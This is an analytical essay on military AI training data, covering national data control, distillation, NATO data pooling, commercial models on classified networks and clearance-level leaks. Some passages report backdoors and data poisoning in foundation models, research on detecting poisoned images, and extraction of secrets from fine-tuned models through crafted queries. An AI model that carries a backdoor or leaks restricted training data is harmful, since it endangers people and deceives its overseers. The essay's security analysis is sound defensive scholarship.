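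Two obvious objections are that this would be expensive and that companies would resist. Kot and colleagues reply that the benefits would outweigh the cost in the medium term, and that companies would accept weaker rights over their own data in return for access to everyone else's. They may be right about small firms, but a large supplier with the best archive in its field would give up more than it received. They do not estimate what it would cost to win over such a company.

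One risk of public control is that armed forces may collect personal information about soldiers and civilians simply because AI can now process it. Kot and colleagues acknowledge this danger and therefore want outside monitoring and limits on collection. If a ministry took over a contractor's archive without those limits, it would solve its problem with the supplier, but the people in the footage would be no better protected.

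### Control in China, Russia and the United States

China's Data Security Law of 2021 requires organisations to cooperate when police or state security agencies need data to protect national security. Under the National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010, the state can also requisition civilian equipment, facilities and other goods after it orders a mobilisation, although the law does not list data by name. These powers give Beijing a claim on maps, satellite images and civilian drone video that a Western ministry would usually have to buy. They cannot produce combat footage that no Chinese company has, and China has not fought a major war since 1979.

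Russia has plenty of footage, and its defence ministry now offers it to developers. In October 2026 the ministry announced a service that provides processed video of combat flights by first-person-view drones (which a pilot steers using an onboard camera), other multirotor drones and fixed-wing aircraft. More than 40 organisations had joined, according to Sputnik's *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026). Sputnik, a Russian state outlet relaying the ministry's account, gave no figures for the size of the collection and no results from models trained on it.

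Even so, the announcement weakens the claim that Ukraine can deny its main enemy a data advantage. Ukraine can keep its footage from Russia, but Russia films the same war from the other side. Ukraine's archive mostly shows Russian equipment, which is what NATO countries want their models to recognise. Russia's presumably shows Ukrainian equipment, much of it Western, and could be valuable to any state preparing to fight a Western army. Withholding footage therefore works better against countries that have no access to either archive.

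The United States has a different problem, because much of its data is already inside the government but out of reach. In 2021, a set of orders known as the data decrees required the Pentagon's components to share as much data as possible and to treat it as belonging to the whole department. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 directed them to comply with those decrees, keep catalogues of their data and justify refusals to share. The repeated instruction suggests that the decrees had not been enough. National control of data does little for engineers if other government offices will not share it with them.

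### Copying a model without its data

Supporters of national control also assume that a state that guards its data keeps the advantage they provide. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, can bypass this protection. A rival that has unlabelled drone frames and can query the owner's finished model can record its answer f(x; θ) for each frame x. It can then train its own model, g, with parameters φ, to minimise the average loss L(g(x; φ), f(x; θ)). The owner's answers serve as labels, so the rival doesn't need to see the original training data.

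On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

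The Chinese officials have a point. Developers commonly use distillation, often to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and it is not illegal in itself. The American complaint is about distilling somebody else's model without permission. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict this when the aim is to build a competitor. Accounts also differ on how much China has gained. One American official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among several.

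The accusations concern general models that companies sell online, where a customer can ask many questions. A detector on a Ukrainian drone is harder to copy. An enemy who captures the drone has to get past the encryption and run the model before recording its answers. The enemy also needs suitable pictures, because the copy learns only from the frames the enemy chooses. A state can therefore protect a military model better than a company can protect a public chatbot, if the state keeps the model as secure as the data.

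That becomes harder when the state has partners. Denmark may use the results of its training in its own defence systems, and British companies hope to build products on the results of theirs. A partner could run a model trained on Ukrainian data over its own drone video, save the model's outputs as labels and use them to train a new model, without downloading any Ukrainian footage. The public announcements of the British and Danish agreements do not address this. Ukraine could forbid it by contract but would struggle to detect a breach. Ukraine would still have the newer footage, which the partner would need once Russian vehicles had changed so much that the new model no longer recognised them reliably.

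## The case for pooling data among allies

Germany, Britain and Denmark use Ukrainian data on terms that Ukraine sets. Supporters of pooling want allies to share more evenly, with every member contributing data and able to train on the combined set. They argue that the allies' combined data would cover more places, seasons and equipment than any one ally's. They also argue that forces fighting side by side need systems that agree. If a Polish drone's model classifies a vehicle as a tank and a German drone's model classifies it as a truck, the two units may waste time arguing or fire at different targets.

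### What each ally can add

Ryseff (2020), an analyst at the American research organisation RAND, made an early version of the case in *The United States Can Only Achieve AI Dominance with Its Allies*. Ryseff argued that the variety of data matters as well as the volume, in response to the fear that China would win at AI because its large population and lax privacy rules give it more data. American technology companies had users on most continents, while Chinese companies' data came mostly from China and were a poor guide to anywhere else. The Pentagon could gain a similar advantage from its allies, who drive and fly NATO equipment all over the world.

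The commercial part of this argument is weaker now that TikTok and Chinese AI models have users in many countries, but the military part still makes sense. Finland can film vehicles in snow and forest, and Greece can film them on dry hillsides. Bulgaria still operates Soviet-designed armour, so it can photograph those vehicles from every side and label the images with certainty. A model trained only on images from German exercise grounds would have to process many of these vehicles and settings for the first time in a war.

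Ryseff complained that engineers could not easily combine data from US Army tanks with data from Marine Corps tanks, let alone British ones. Ryseff proposed a ten-year plan with targets that allies would test in their annual exercises. For example, American and South Korean units could draw spare parts from each other while both sides checked that their logistics databases combined into a single forecast of their needs. Ryseff argued that people have to practise using two datasets together before they can rely on them, so a written specification is not enough.

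Allies also disagree about autonomous weapons. Ryseff suggested promising partners that nobody would train such systems on their data without explicit consent. That promise would be harder to keep than it sounds, because a detector that alerts a human operator can also steer a drone in its final approach to a target. The consent would therefore have to cover later uses of the model as well as its training.

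### A European pool or a NATO-wide one

Europeans have to decide whether the pool should include the United States. Chatham House's *For NATO’s collective defence, Europe must lead on data sharing* (2025) acknowledged the risks of relying on American cloud companies and mentioned an intelligence leak from the US administration. But it regarded a NATO-wide approach as the "only viable option" for the time being, because replacing American infrastructure would be hugely expensive and could take decades.

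Seventeen months later, ICDS (2026), an Estonian think tank, put more weight on independence. It argues that Washington has set aside many of the concerns behind NATO's AI strategy in order to compete with China, and that European allies must be able to use AI in defence without the United States. It wants them to build an entire European AI ecosystem. Its argument is more about advanced models than data, but European models would need European training data, and no single country on the continent has enough.

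A European pool would be useful insurance, but a poor substitute for one that includes data from American satellites and aircraft. The two could coexist if they used the same formats. The GLOBSEC US Foundation worries that they won't, because NATO gives priority to systems that work together and the European Union to technological sovereignty. It calls this danger "unmanaged decoupling". A country that belongs to both NATO and the EU might then have to prepare the same footage twice.

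Allies also have to agree on where to keep the data. A British defence official listed nine dimensions of "sovereignty" for cloud services, according to RUSI's *Cloud Capabilities and Obstacles to Adoption for NATO*, and other allies define the word differently. Zuber and Herr (2026) point out in *Fusion on paper or in practice* that France, Germany and the United States each have their own security certification for cloud providers. They argue that these clashing rules make cooperation harder without making anyone safer.

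### How allied sharing works

NATO has no central intelligence agency. It relies on 32 national systems, and each government decides what to share, when and with whom. Many exchanges take place under agreements between two governments. Thirty-two countries make 496 possible pairs, so covering the whole alliance with such agreements would take a great deal of negotiation.

One agreement among several countries can replace many agreements between pairs of countries. Lin-Greenberg (2020), in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, cites the 1946 agreement between Britain and the United States that underlies the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership that also includes Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The agreement committed its members to share raw intercepted communications "continuously, currently, and without request", which few other allies trust one another enough to do.

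Most sharing follows originator control, a rule that lets whoever supplied intelligence decide who else may see it. If Estonia gives Germany a radar recording, Germany must ask Estonia before passing it to Spain. Without the rule, Estonia would have to trust every country that Germany trusts, and would probably share less. The drawback is that Germany must ask again for each new recipient. It may also have to ask before training a model on the recording, if Estonia supplied it only for tracking aircraft.

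A file usually carries a classification level, which reflects how much damage disclosure would do, and a release marking, which lists the countries that may receive it. A secret file may therefore be open to all of NATO, while a less sensitive one is open to only two members. Governments can add further limits, known as national caveats. JALLC (2025), NATO's centre for learning lessons from operations, named caveats and a lack of standardisation among the obstacles to sharing information for air and space operations.

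Developments Today's *NATO sees governance, not data supply, as the bottleneck* reports that Major General Paul Lynch, a senior NATO intelligence official, said members rely on exceptions and workarounds to share even commercially generated information. Buying data through NATO's new marketplace will therefore not be enough if the release rules stay the same.

Once governments agree on the rules, they can build a network based on them. Janes, a defence publisher, describes one that lets American commanders and their allied counterparts chat, email and exchange files fairly freely, as long as the data stays inside the network and within its classification limit.

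Allies also need common formats and procedures. Australia, Britain and the United States are close partners in the AUKUS defence pact, but CEPA found that they had no shared standard for certifying that data are handled safely. As a result, they could not exchange even the least sensitive data, and their staff could not turn on their cameras in online meetings. One interviewee told CEPA that agreeing on a NATO standard takes about two years, and NATO cannot force members to follow it.

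For training, the labels also have to match. Suppose Polish annotators label a BMP-2, a tracked vehicle that carries infantry, an "infantry fighting vehicle", while Spanish annotators label it a "tank". Each team may be consistent, but the merged dataset has two labels for the same kind of picture. If the labels are split evenly, the model gets the lowest average penalty in training by dividing the score between them. It is then uncertain about a vehicle that both countries can recognise.

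Privacy law can keep allies from pooling data. An interviewee told CEPA that European tank crews have to switch off their vehicles' smart functions whenever they meet pedestrians, because the law forbids collecting data on civilians in peacetime. An American crew could record the same scene, but sharing the recording with European allies would cause problems.

### How one source can restrict a whole dataset

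Suppose Estonia, Germany and Poland each contribute 100,000 labelled images of Russian vehicles and let every NATO member use them. Britain adds 3,000 images of a rare radar vehicle but shares them only with the other Five Eyes countries, because they come from a sensor whose abilities it wants to hide.

Write Rᵢ for the set of countries that may receive source i. The merged dataset can go only to countries that appear in every set:

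R = R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ

Here, only Britain, Canada and the United States can receive the collection, although Estonia, Germany and Poland supplied 99% of the images. Adding a source can reduce the number of countries allowed to receive the collection but can never increase it. Classification works similarly, because a merged file normally takes the highest level of any of its parts. A pool can therefore become less useful to most of its members as it grows.

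A model trained on the merged images is harder to separate by country than the images themselves, because its parameters, θ, depend on all 303,000 of them. Repeated queries might expose details of the British images, and anyone who saw how well the model recognised the radar vehicle might infer that somebody had photographed one well. A cautious security officer would therefore probably extend the British restriction to the model, and a Polish unit could not then borrow a drone that carried it.

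There are ways around this, but each has a drawback. Engineers could train one model on the 300,000 unrestricted images for everyone, then fine-tune a copy on the British images for the three permitted countries. Allied systems would then classify the radar vehicle differently, the kind of mismatch that pooling is supposed to prevent. Britain could instead blur the images and remove their technical details until they no longer revealed the sensor, but a model would learn less from them. Federated learning, in which each party keeps its data and sends only model updates, would protect the images but would not settle who may have the finished model.

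Britain might also release the model without the images. But Lynch wants NATO analysts to understand a model's training data and assumptions, according to ISS Tracker's *NATO governance policies need updating*. A Polish analyst without access to the British images could not understand the model's training data.

### NATO's Data Backbone

In May 2026, British, French and Estonian forces trained together in southern Estonia. The British and French soldiers had military phones that showed their own country's positions on a map, but not each other's positions or the data from an Estonian radar scanning for hostile drones, so they could not easily work out who was best placed to shoot a drone down. ABC News' *For NATO's new data sharing system the biggest hurdle is politics* (2026), an Associated Press report, adds that even identical equipment does not solve the problem. In another exercise,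 Italian troops had the same phones and software as the Americans but could not exchange data with them, so American soldiers photographed their maps and posted the pictures in a group chat.

Engineers at a US Army laboratory in Wiesbaden, Germany, built the Data Backbone to fix this. It connects national systems so that data from a radar in one country can appear on a map in another. Linking 100 systems directly to one another would take 4,950 connections, but linking each to a common point takes only 100. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that allies first used it together at a four-day event in Wiesbaden in June, when engineers sent Lithuanian radar data through it to systems that Finnish platoon leaders would use. By then, six other countries had joined the United States on the network.

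The army has also tested the Backbone in controlled settings in Romania and Britain. The system supports NATO's plan to defend its eastern flank, and the plan aims for an initial ability to counter drones in 2027, according to Adamowski (2026) in *US Army officials want unique ‘data backbone’ to power NATO eastern defense*.

Colonel Teddy Kleisner of the US Army said that all NATO members had agreed to support the Backbone and that the remaining difficulties were bureaucratic. But each country decides what data to share through it. The system is designed for unclassified data, and deciding what to declassify can take weeks. Britain is helping to develop the system but "will not declassify sensitive military information simply to share it through the network", its defence ministry said in Hürriyet Daily News' *NATO’s data-sharing system faces political hurdle*. Noah Sylvia of RUSI doubted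 that the system could do much in operations unless members declassified more.

One of the Backbone's engineers compared it to the internet, because "no one owns it and all allies can use it". The software is open source, so allies can read the code and contribute fixes, but the US Army currently maintains it and supplies the security updates. ECFR's *NATO's digital arsenal* raises the same issue about American drone software that is nominally open source but depends on the US Air Force for integration and updates. An ally that wanted real independence would need engineers who could run the Backbone without American help.

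The Backbone carries operational data, such as the current position of a hostile drone. It is not a pool of training data, though it could help to create one. Ukraine's Delta system, which inspired the Backbone, shows the value of keeping the data. Major Ben Schiff, who led work on the Backbone, described a day when unusually many Russian missiles got through Ukraine's air defences. Engineers searched Delta's records and found in less than an hour that the missiles were diving from a different altitude, a change that live positions alone would not have revealed. Ukraine moved its defences in response.

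To train a model on the Backbone's data, allies would first have to store the data, including the raw radar returns or video behind each symbol on the map. Somebody would have to confirm what each object was and label it to a common standard. Each ally contributing data would have to permit its use for training as well as live use, and the allies would have to agree in advance on who could receive the resulting model. They would also need shared computers to train it on and a test set that covered all their territories.

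Slow declassification limits the Backbone in operations, but it would do much less harm to AI training. A drone's position may be useless after ten minutes, but a recording of its radar signature can still be valuable after a six-week review. The review would also give allies time to remove details that could expose their sensors or troops.

### Lin-Greenberg's obstacles

Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist, favours cooperation on AI but argues that the technology worsens several old alliance problems, including inequality between members. If AI becomes necessary for fighting and only some allies have it, those allies will have to do more of the work and may resent doing so. In NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999, many members had few precision-guided weapons or too little training to use them, so a small group carried out most of the campaign. In November 2026, ICDS found that European members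 had adopted AI unevenly.

Pooling data could narrow this gap, because contributing recordings and running a finished model costs much less than building one. Ukraine is poorer than almost every NATO member but has data that Britain and Germany want. Countries that only receive models would still depend on those that train them, but they would be better off than with no models.

Allies' reluctance to share is a harder problem. They usually exchange finished intelligence, which are reports that omit technical details about the source. AI needs large numbers of raw files, which can reveal how good a sensor is and what it misses. Governments also fear that allies will misuse what they share. Lin-Greenberg notes that Turkey may have used intelligence shared for the campaign against Islamic State to target Kurdish forces in Syria.

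In response, Lin-Greenberg cites precedents. The Five Eyes have exchanged raw intercepts for decades, and in Afghanistan NATO built a network on which forces from more than three dozen countries shared battlefield information. Neither precedent fits exactly, because the Five Eyes are a small group with unusual trust and the Afghan network carried information for a war its members were already fighting together. But they do show that governments will share sensitive data when they see a strong enough need.

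Lin-Greenberg also suggests secure multiparty computation, which lets parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs. Suppose three allies want to add up their counts of enemy vehicles. Estonia has counted 40, which it splits into three random numbers that add up to 40, such as 13, 75 and −48. It keeps one and gives one to each partner. The others do the same with their counts. Each ally adds the three numbers it now holds and announces the sum, and the three sums add up to the total. No ally learns another's count from the numbers it received. Training a detector this way takes far more computing than addition, and hiding the inputs also makes it harder to spot a false one.

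Faster warfare may also strain joint decisions. If AI finds a target that will disappear in minutes, governments have little time to consult. They may also differ in how much they trust the system. In a 2018 survey that Lin-Greenberg cites, 21% of Canadians trusted AI, compared with 43% of Turks. The survey is old and covered the public rather than commanders, but a similar gap between allies could matter in a crisis.

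NATO has dealt with shorter deadlines before. In the late 1970s, better-equipped Warsaw Pact forces cut the time NATO expected to have for a decision from a week to four days, so NATO gave senior commanders more authority to order defensive measures without waiting for politicians. Governments could agree on similar rules for AI in advance, though a junior officer with that authority might use force in ways those governments did not want. Kunertova, writing for the Atlantic Council, warns that military AI leaves more room for human error and miscalculation.

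Pooled training data could reduce disputes because allied models would be more likely to give the same answer, but they would also be more likely to make the same mistake. If two models each miss 10% of enemy vehicles and their errors are unrelated, they will both miss the same vehicle only 1% of the time. If the allies use the same model on the same pictures, they will miss the same 10%. A pool should therefore let members train different models on the shared data and compare the results.

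Lin-Greenberg's remaining worry is that rivals could interfere. An enemy could send troops fake orders in a commander's cloned voice, or poison the pooled data through the member with the weakest data protection. Common security standards are the obvious response, and CEPA suggests that NATO could bar members from joint projects if they do not follow agreed standards. Having several contributors can also help. If four allied radars track a drone and a fifth detects nothing, engineers know which feed to check. This comparison works less well for training images that only one country could have taken, such as the British pictures of the radar vehicle, because other members have no images of their own to check them against.

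## The case for keeping military AI apart from open and commercial data

An army that adopts a commercial foundation model usually cannot find out who wrote, photographed or labelled most of its training material, whereas allies who pool data at least know which country supplied each image. On the most cautious of the four views, this is a reason to keep such models out of military systems.

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker set out this view in detail in *Mind the Gap* (2024). Heidy Khlaaf is chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, and a former safety engineer at OpenAI. In 2024 the policy debate was mostly about whether AI would help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Governments had responded by requiring reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and some people wanted companies to keep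 their models' parameters secret. Khlaaf and colleagues argued that these measures missed the uses of AI that already endangered civilians, namely intelligence, surveillance and targeting. They thought training data mattered more for these uses than the amount of computing.

### From personal data to weapons

The argument for separation begins with personal data, which developers of commercial models scrape from the web or buy from brokers. An intelligence service can find people using the same records that help advertisers find customers. Outsiders can query a finished model to test whether a particular record was in its training data, or to make it reproduce parts of that data. American limits on bulk exports of personal data did not cover models trained on that data.

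The case for separation is weakest on personal data. Khlaaf and colleagues point to Lavender and Gospel, Israeli systems that used personal data to support targeting in Gaza, but acknowledge that neither is a foundation model. The Duke team showed that a rival could buy an American officer's home address from a broker for less than a dollar. That address would probably be more recent than one a chatbot could provide. A foundation model is more dangerous as a tool for searching millions of such records than as a store of them, and it could still search them if personal data were removed from its training.

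The argument about tampering is stronger. Anyone can post material on the web for a developer to collect, and the people who label data or rate a model's answers can also distort what the model learns. Armed forces normally require traceability for critical systems, meaning a documented history of every component. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that commercial foundation models have no such history for their data or the human labour behind them. Without it, a buyer can't rule out tampering, though its absence doesn't prove that any took place.

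Military use then brings both weaknesses into defence systems. A drone built on a model with a backdoor may inherit the backdoor, and an attacker may get past any safeguards added later. Khlaaf and colleagues go further and say that researchers can always construct attacks that work across all existing foundation models. This overstates the military risk, because an enemy still has to get the attack into a closed network. An enemy could do that by planting it in documents that intelligence analysts collect or on vehicles that drones film.

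Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that it "may be necessary to insulate" both military AI systems and personal data from commercial foundation models. This is more cautious than calling for a ban, and it combines two proposals that a government could adopt separately. Companies and legislators would need to keep personal data out of commercial models, which would limit what rivals could learn from those models. Defence ministries would protect their own systems by keeping commercial models out of them.

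They also recommend requiring traceability for all military AI and extending limits on personal data to models trained on that data. They leave open whether armed forces can develop their own foundation models without commercial sources, and whether such models would be more accurate and protect secrets better, and they want governments to assess both questions.

### The Pentagon's turn towards commercial models

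In 2024 Khlaaf and colleagues quoted Jane Rathbun, the US Navy's chief information officer, who shared their doubts about commercial models. She had warned that the models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and had not recommended them for operations. Pentagon policy has since moved in the opposite direction. In its January AI strategy, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the defence department, demands the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. The department tells staff to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not fully behave as intended.

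In May the War Department reached agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, according to its *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. The companies will deploy their AI on two kinds of classified network, one for information up to the secret level and one for highly restricted data, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). Anthropic was left out after a dispute over military uses of its models. DefenseScoop (2026) noted that it had earlier been the only original partner on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform whose models were also used in classified work.

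The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) drew on more than 400 pages of contract documents with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Besides selling access, the companies are allowed to receive military test datasets and mission briefings, and the documents call for "iterative refinement" of models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. OpenAI engineers are allowed to work inside combatant commands. The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own products. Khlaaf, who wants independent assessments instead, told the outlet that this was a conflict of interest.

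Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reported for Reuters that Chinese researchers have used OpenAI and Anthropic models to train defence systems. This supports the fear that commercial models spread military capability to rival armed forces, but it doesn't show that personal data made the models useful. Keeping commercial models out of American weapons would not have prevented the researchers from using them.

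### Why engineers still use open data

The main objection to separation is practical. Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025), at the Dutch research organisation TNO, write in *AutoDetect* that building military image recognition without open datasets or pretrained models is extremely slow and sometimes impossible. They still take the danger of poisoned data seriously, and their paper is about detecting poisoned images, although the attack they tested needed a substantial share of the data to be poisoned.

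Their own work illustrates the difficulty, because they found so few military datasets that they had to collect and annotate pictures of vehicles themselves, and the result was small and not very varied. A model trained from scratch has to learn to recognise even edges, wheels and shadows from military images. A model that has already learned these from millions of ordinary photographs needs only enough military images to learn how a tank differs from a tractor, and even Ukraine started from publicly available models.

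Another reply is that military AI is too varied for one rule. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that criticisms of one kind of system often do not apply to another. Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company that has offered its services to Ukraine, claims to have 10 billion images of faces, including 2 billion from Russian social media. Without personal data from the web, it would have no product. A tank detector doesn't need faces, so engineers could remove them from its training images with little loss. Palantir's MetaConstellation combines satellite and radar data with social media posts, so cutting it off from the web would remove part of its purpose.

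These replies weaken the case for total separation, but not the case for traceability. An engineer who has to use an open dataset can still record its version and source, and keep it out of systems where a hidden fault could kill someone.

### Degrees of separation

The strictest option is to train a model from scratch on vetted data. This keeps out material that strangers posted on the web and any backdoor in a commercial model. Thorough vetting also keeps out civilians' personal data. However, a dishonest annotator could still corrupt the data, as could an enemy who parks decoys where drones will film them. Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that a purely military model would still make mistakes, and that people who can observe its answers might still extract its training data, which would now be military secrets.

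A less strict option is to fine-tune a commercial model on a closed network. Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026) describes further training of Nemotron, an open Nvidia model, to speed up intelligence work for a Department of War customer. If the army runs a copy on its own computers, it doesn't need to send its questions or training data to the developer. The closed network also keeps out strangers who might query the model for secrets. But the army still gets whatever the developer's data put into the model, including personal information and possibly a backdoor. Fine-tuning on classified files adds a risk by putting secrets into the parameters.

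The third option leaves the commercial model unchanged and controls which documents it may retrieve. Fortune (2026) described a small group of companies that build these controls around commercial models so that organisations can use the models without exposing their secrets. Keeping classified files in a database protects secrets better than fine-tuning the model on them, but only if the model also runs on a secure network, because the software sends it the contents of every file it retrieves. These controls do not protect against faults in the model or false reports in the database.

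An army can combine these options. It could train a small vehicle detector from scratch, because an undetected backdoor in it might be lethal, and use a commercial language model with filtered retrieval to summarise maintenance records.

### What separation would cost

Khlaaf and colleagues do not estimate the cost of a purely military foundation model, but a rough calculation puts the computing cost of training one at about $140 million. This assumes that training takes 10²⁶ operations, the old American reporting threshold, on chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and cost $2 an hour to rent. Training would take about 69 million chip-hours, or nearly five months on 20,000 chips. Staff, failed experiments and data would add to the bill, and the best commercial models probably use more computing. The United States could afford this, since its 2025 contracts with the four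 AI companies were worth up to $200 million each, but it would be much harder for Estonia.

Finding enough vetted data may be harder than paying for chips. Suppose a language model needs 10 trillion words of training text. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year reads 30 million words in that year, so reading all the text once would take more than 300,000 person-years. Software would have to do most of the checking, and the army would then have to trust the software. A smaller collection would be easier to vet but would probably produce a weaker general model.

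Separating military AI from open and commercial data would weaken language models most, because their usefulness depends on broad knowledge. A drone detector should lose much less performance, because it does one narrow task and, as Avengers found, small models can do such work well.

Restrictions on how people may use a model also reduce its value. An American official said in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) that 20 minutes of work at home with Anthropic's Claude would take four hours on government systems. The official blamed the inability to build agents or connect the government platform to an inbox. This one person's estimate is therefore little evidence of how well a model trained only on vetted data would perform.

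Security checks take time even when the army changes nothing in the model. In June, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to reach GenAI.mil in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). It arrived on 31 August, after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). Switching away from a commercial model is also slow. By 10 September, months after its break with Anthropic, the Pentagon had moved about 90% of the classified work that used Anthropic's models to other suppliers. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake.

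### Training on classified data

The Pentagon has decided to run commercial models on classified networks. Letting companies train models on classified data is a separate decision, because training can store parts of that data in the model, while a model that only processes a file need not retain it.

The Pentagon plans to let companies such as OpenAI and xAI train copies of their models on classified data, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. The training would take place in accredited data centres, and the material could include surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would need a security clearance to see them. The Pentagon intends to test how well the models perform before allowing the training.

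The official documents are less explicit about the plan for companies to train AI on classified files. The January strategy allows the Pentagon's AI office to direct the release of any departmental data to cleared users with a valid purpose, but does not mention such training. The May announcement covers deployment for "lawful operational use". The documents make the plan plausible, but they do not show that the Pentagon has given final approval or that training has begun.

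Whoever owns the files, a contract would have to specify who controls the trained copy, including whether the company may take it out of the data centre, use its answers to train a public model, or reuse lessons its engineers learned. It would also have to specify how the military copy may behave. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported that contract papers obtained by The Intercept included a request for OpenAI to provide a version with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon say this was a draft and that the final contract does not include the clause.

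### Leaks between clearance levels

Keeping a model on a classified network protects its secrets from outsiders, but people on that network are cleared to see different files. Suppose engineers fine-tune a model on 1,000 intelligence reports. Ten come from an informant in a Russian tank factory, and only 12 people are allowed to read them. A supply officer who is cleared for the other 990 asks how many tanks the factory will deliver next month, and the model might output the informant's figure. The officer would then learn the secret without breaking any rules, and the figure could be exact enough to reveal that someone inside the factory is talking.

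A model trained on the full set of reports, D, answers a question x with f(x; θ(D)), which does not depend on who is asking. With retrieval, the answer is f(x, Dᵤ; θ), where Dᵤ contains only the reports that user u may read. If engineers have kept the ten reports out of the model's training, the model cannot reveal them when the supply officer asks a question. Instructing a fine-tuned model to refuse certain users is a weaker protection, because the secret is still in its parameters and a cleverly worded question may extract it.

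As with the pooled images, the safest rule is to restrict the model to people cleared for every report it was trained on, or to train separate copies for groups with different permissions. Ten separately restricted subjects allow up to 1,024 (2¹⁰) combinations of access. Most would never occur, but each copy needed would have to be trained and updated separately.

Removing a secret after training is also difficult. Engineers can try to make a model "unlearn" a record, but Khlaaf and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered the deleted record from the change that unlearning made to the model. That research concerned simple models, so it is weak evidence about large ones. It is more dependable to go back to a copy of the model from before it was trained on the secret and repeat the later training without it.

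Filtered retrieval avoids most of these problems, but it depends on every document having the right marking. A Pentagon memo blamed outdated classification procedures for "dysfunction" that endangered the department's mission (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). The department is now testing AI to manage classification. The filter will show a report to people who should not see it if that AI marks it too low, and analysts may never find a report they need if the AI marks it too high.

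Pentagon leaders are also pressing offices to share more data. "Data hoarding is now a national security risk", Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in remarks published by Air University, the US Air Force's education centre. Wider sharing is riskier when engineers train a model on the data, because one decision to release a file could then expose its contents to everyone who uses the model.

Even correct markings cannot prevent every leak. An analyst may have permission to read fuel orders, railway bookings and notices cancelling leave, none of which is secret by itself. A model given thousands of them might infer the date of an offensive. Someone would have to check the model's answer before the analyst saw it, as well as checking the documents.

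## Does more data make military AI better?

Supporters of buying, guarding and pooling data disagree about where it should come from, but they all expect more data to produce better weapons. Some people also claim that the side with the most data will win. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a congressional committee that "data is the ammunition in an AI war", according to Gizmodo's *DoD Partners Call for Central Database for Training Military AI*. Wang's company sold data labelling, so it stood to gain if Congress agreed. Kai-Fu Lee, a technology investor and author, had compared data to oil and called China the new Saudi Arabia. In 2020 Ryseff described a common belief that data had replaced elite researchers and fast computers as the key to AI.

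### Data for a particular task

*Messier than Oil* (2020), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, questioned this belief. CSET asked whether China's 1.4 billion people, extensive surveillance and access to private companies' data would give it better military AI than the United States. It concluded that comparing the two countries' total data is an oversimplification, because engineers need data for a specific application. Those data become useful once somebody has digitised, cleaned and labelled them for training. CSET expected the country that did this first to have an advantage in that application, however much data its rival had stored. By this standard, the sensor data that American warships record and then discard give the United States no advantage.

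CSET also expected commercial data to matter less in military operations, because military systems need data from the environment where they will work. The Batch, an AI newsletter, gave the example of a self-driving tank. Traffic data from civilian self-driving cars would not help it cross ground full of shell craters.

The argument about totals has held up better than CSET's claim that engineers had little ability to transfer commercial data and models to military uses. Ukraine, for example, started from publicly available models. Even the road data might help the tank a little, though engineers would still have to collect examples of craters that a tank can and cannot cross.

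Grossman and Goldman put more weight on deployment. They argue that a "good enough" model in a working system is worth more than a better one still in the laboratory. They write that projects fail for many reasons. The data may be poor or scarce, or available in training but missing when the model is in use. The computers may be too slow, or the unit may never learn to work with the model. More footage would fix only the scarcity of data. Better data can also reduce the amount that engineers need, so a small specialised model can sometimes match or beat a large general one at the small model's specific task.

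However, they also call the shortage of large amounts of high-quality data a "fundamental limitation" in specialised fields such as warfare. Language models became good at writing software partly because there is plenty of code online and engineers can easily check whether a program works. A prediction about what an enemy brigade will do is much harder to check.

One of their examples is a kind of drone that Ukraine used in 2024 to overcome Russian jamming. Before the drone flies into the jammed area, its operator marks a target on the screen, and a model then follows that patch of pixels from frame to frame. The model can do this without identifying the patch as a tank, so it depends much less on an archive of labelled tank images. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025) describes footage of one failure, in which a Russian Lancet drone locked on to an armoured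 vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. In 2025 Russia regained the advantage with drones controlled through fibre-optic cable. These drones can't be jammed and need no training images.

Grossman and Goldman also describe a case in which gathering everything did help. In Iraq in 2007, the US National Security Agency combined intercepts, satellite images, material from raids and reports from troops to counter roadside bombs. Processing the data in Iraq cut the time to get information to troops from days or weeks to hours or even minutes. But those were operational data about an enemy's current activities, so the case provides little evidence about how much training data a model needs.

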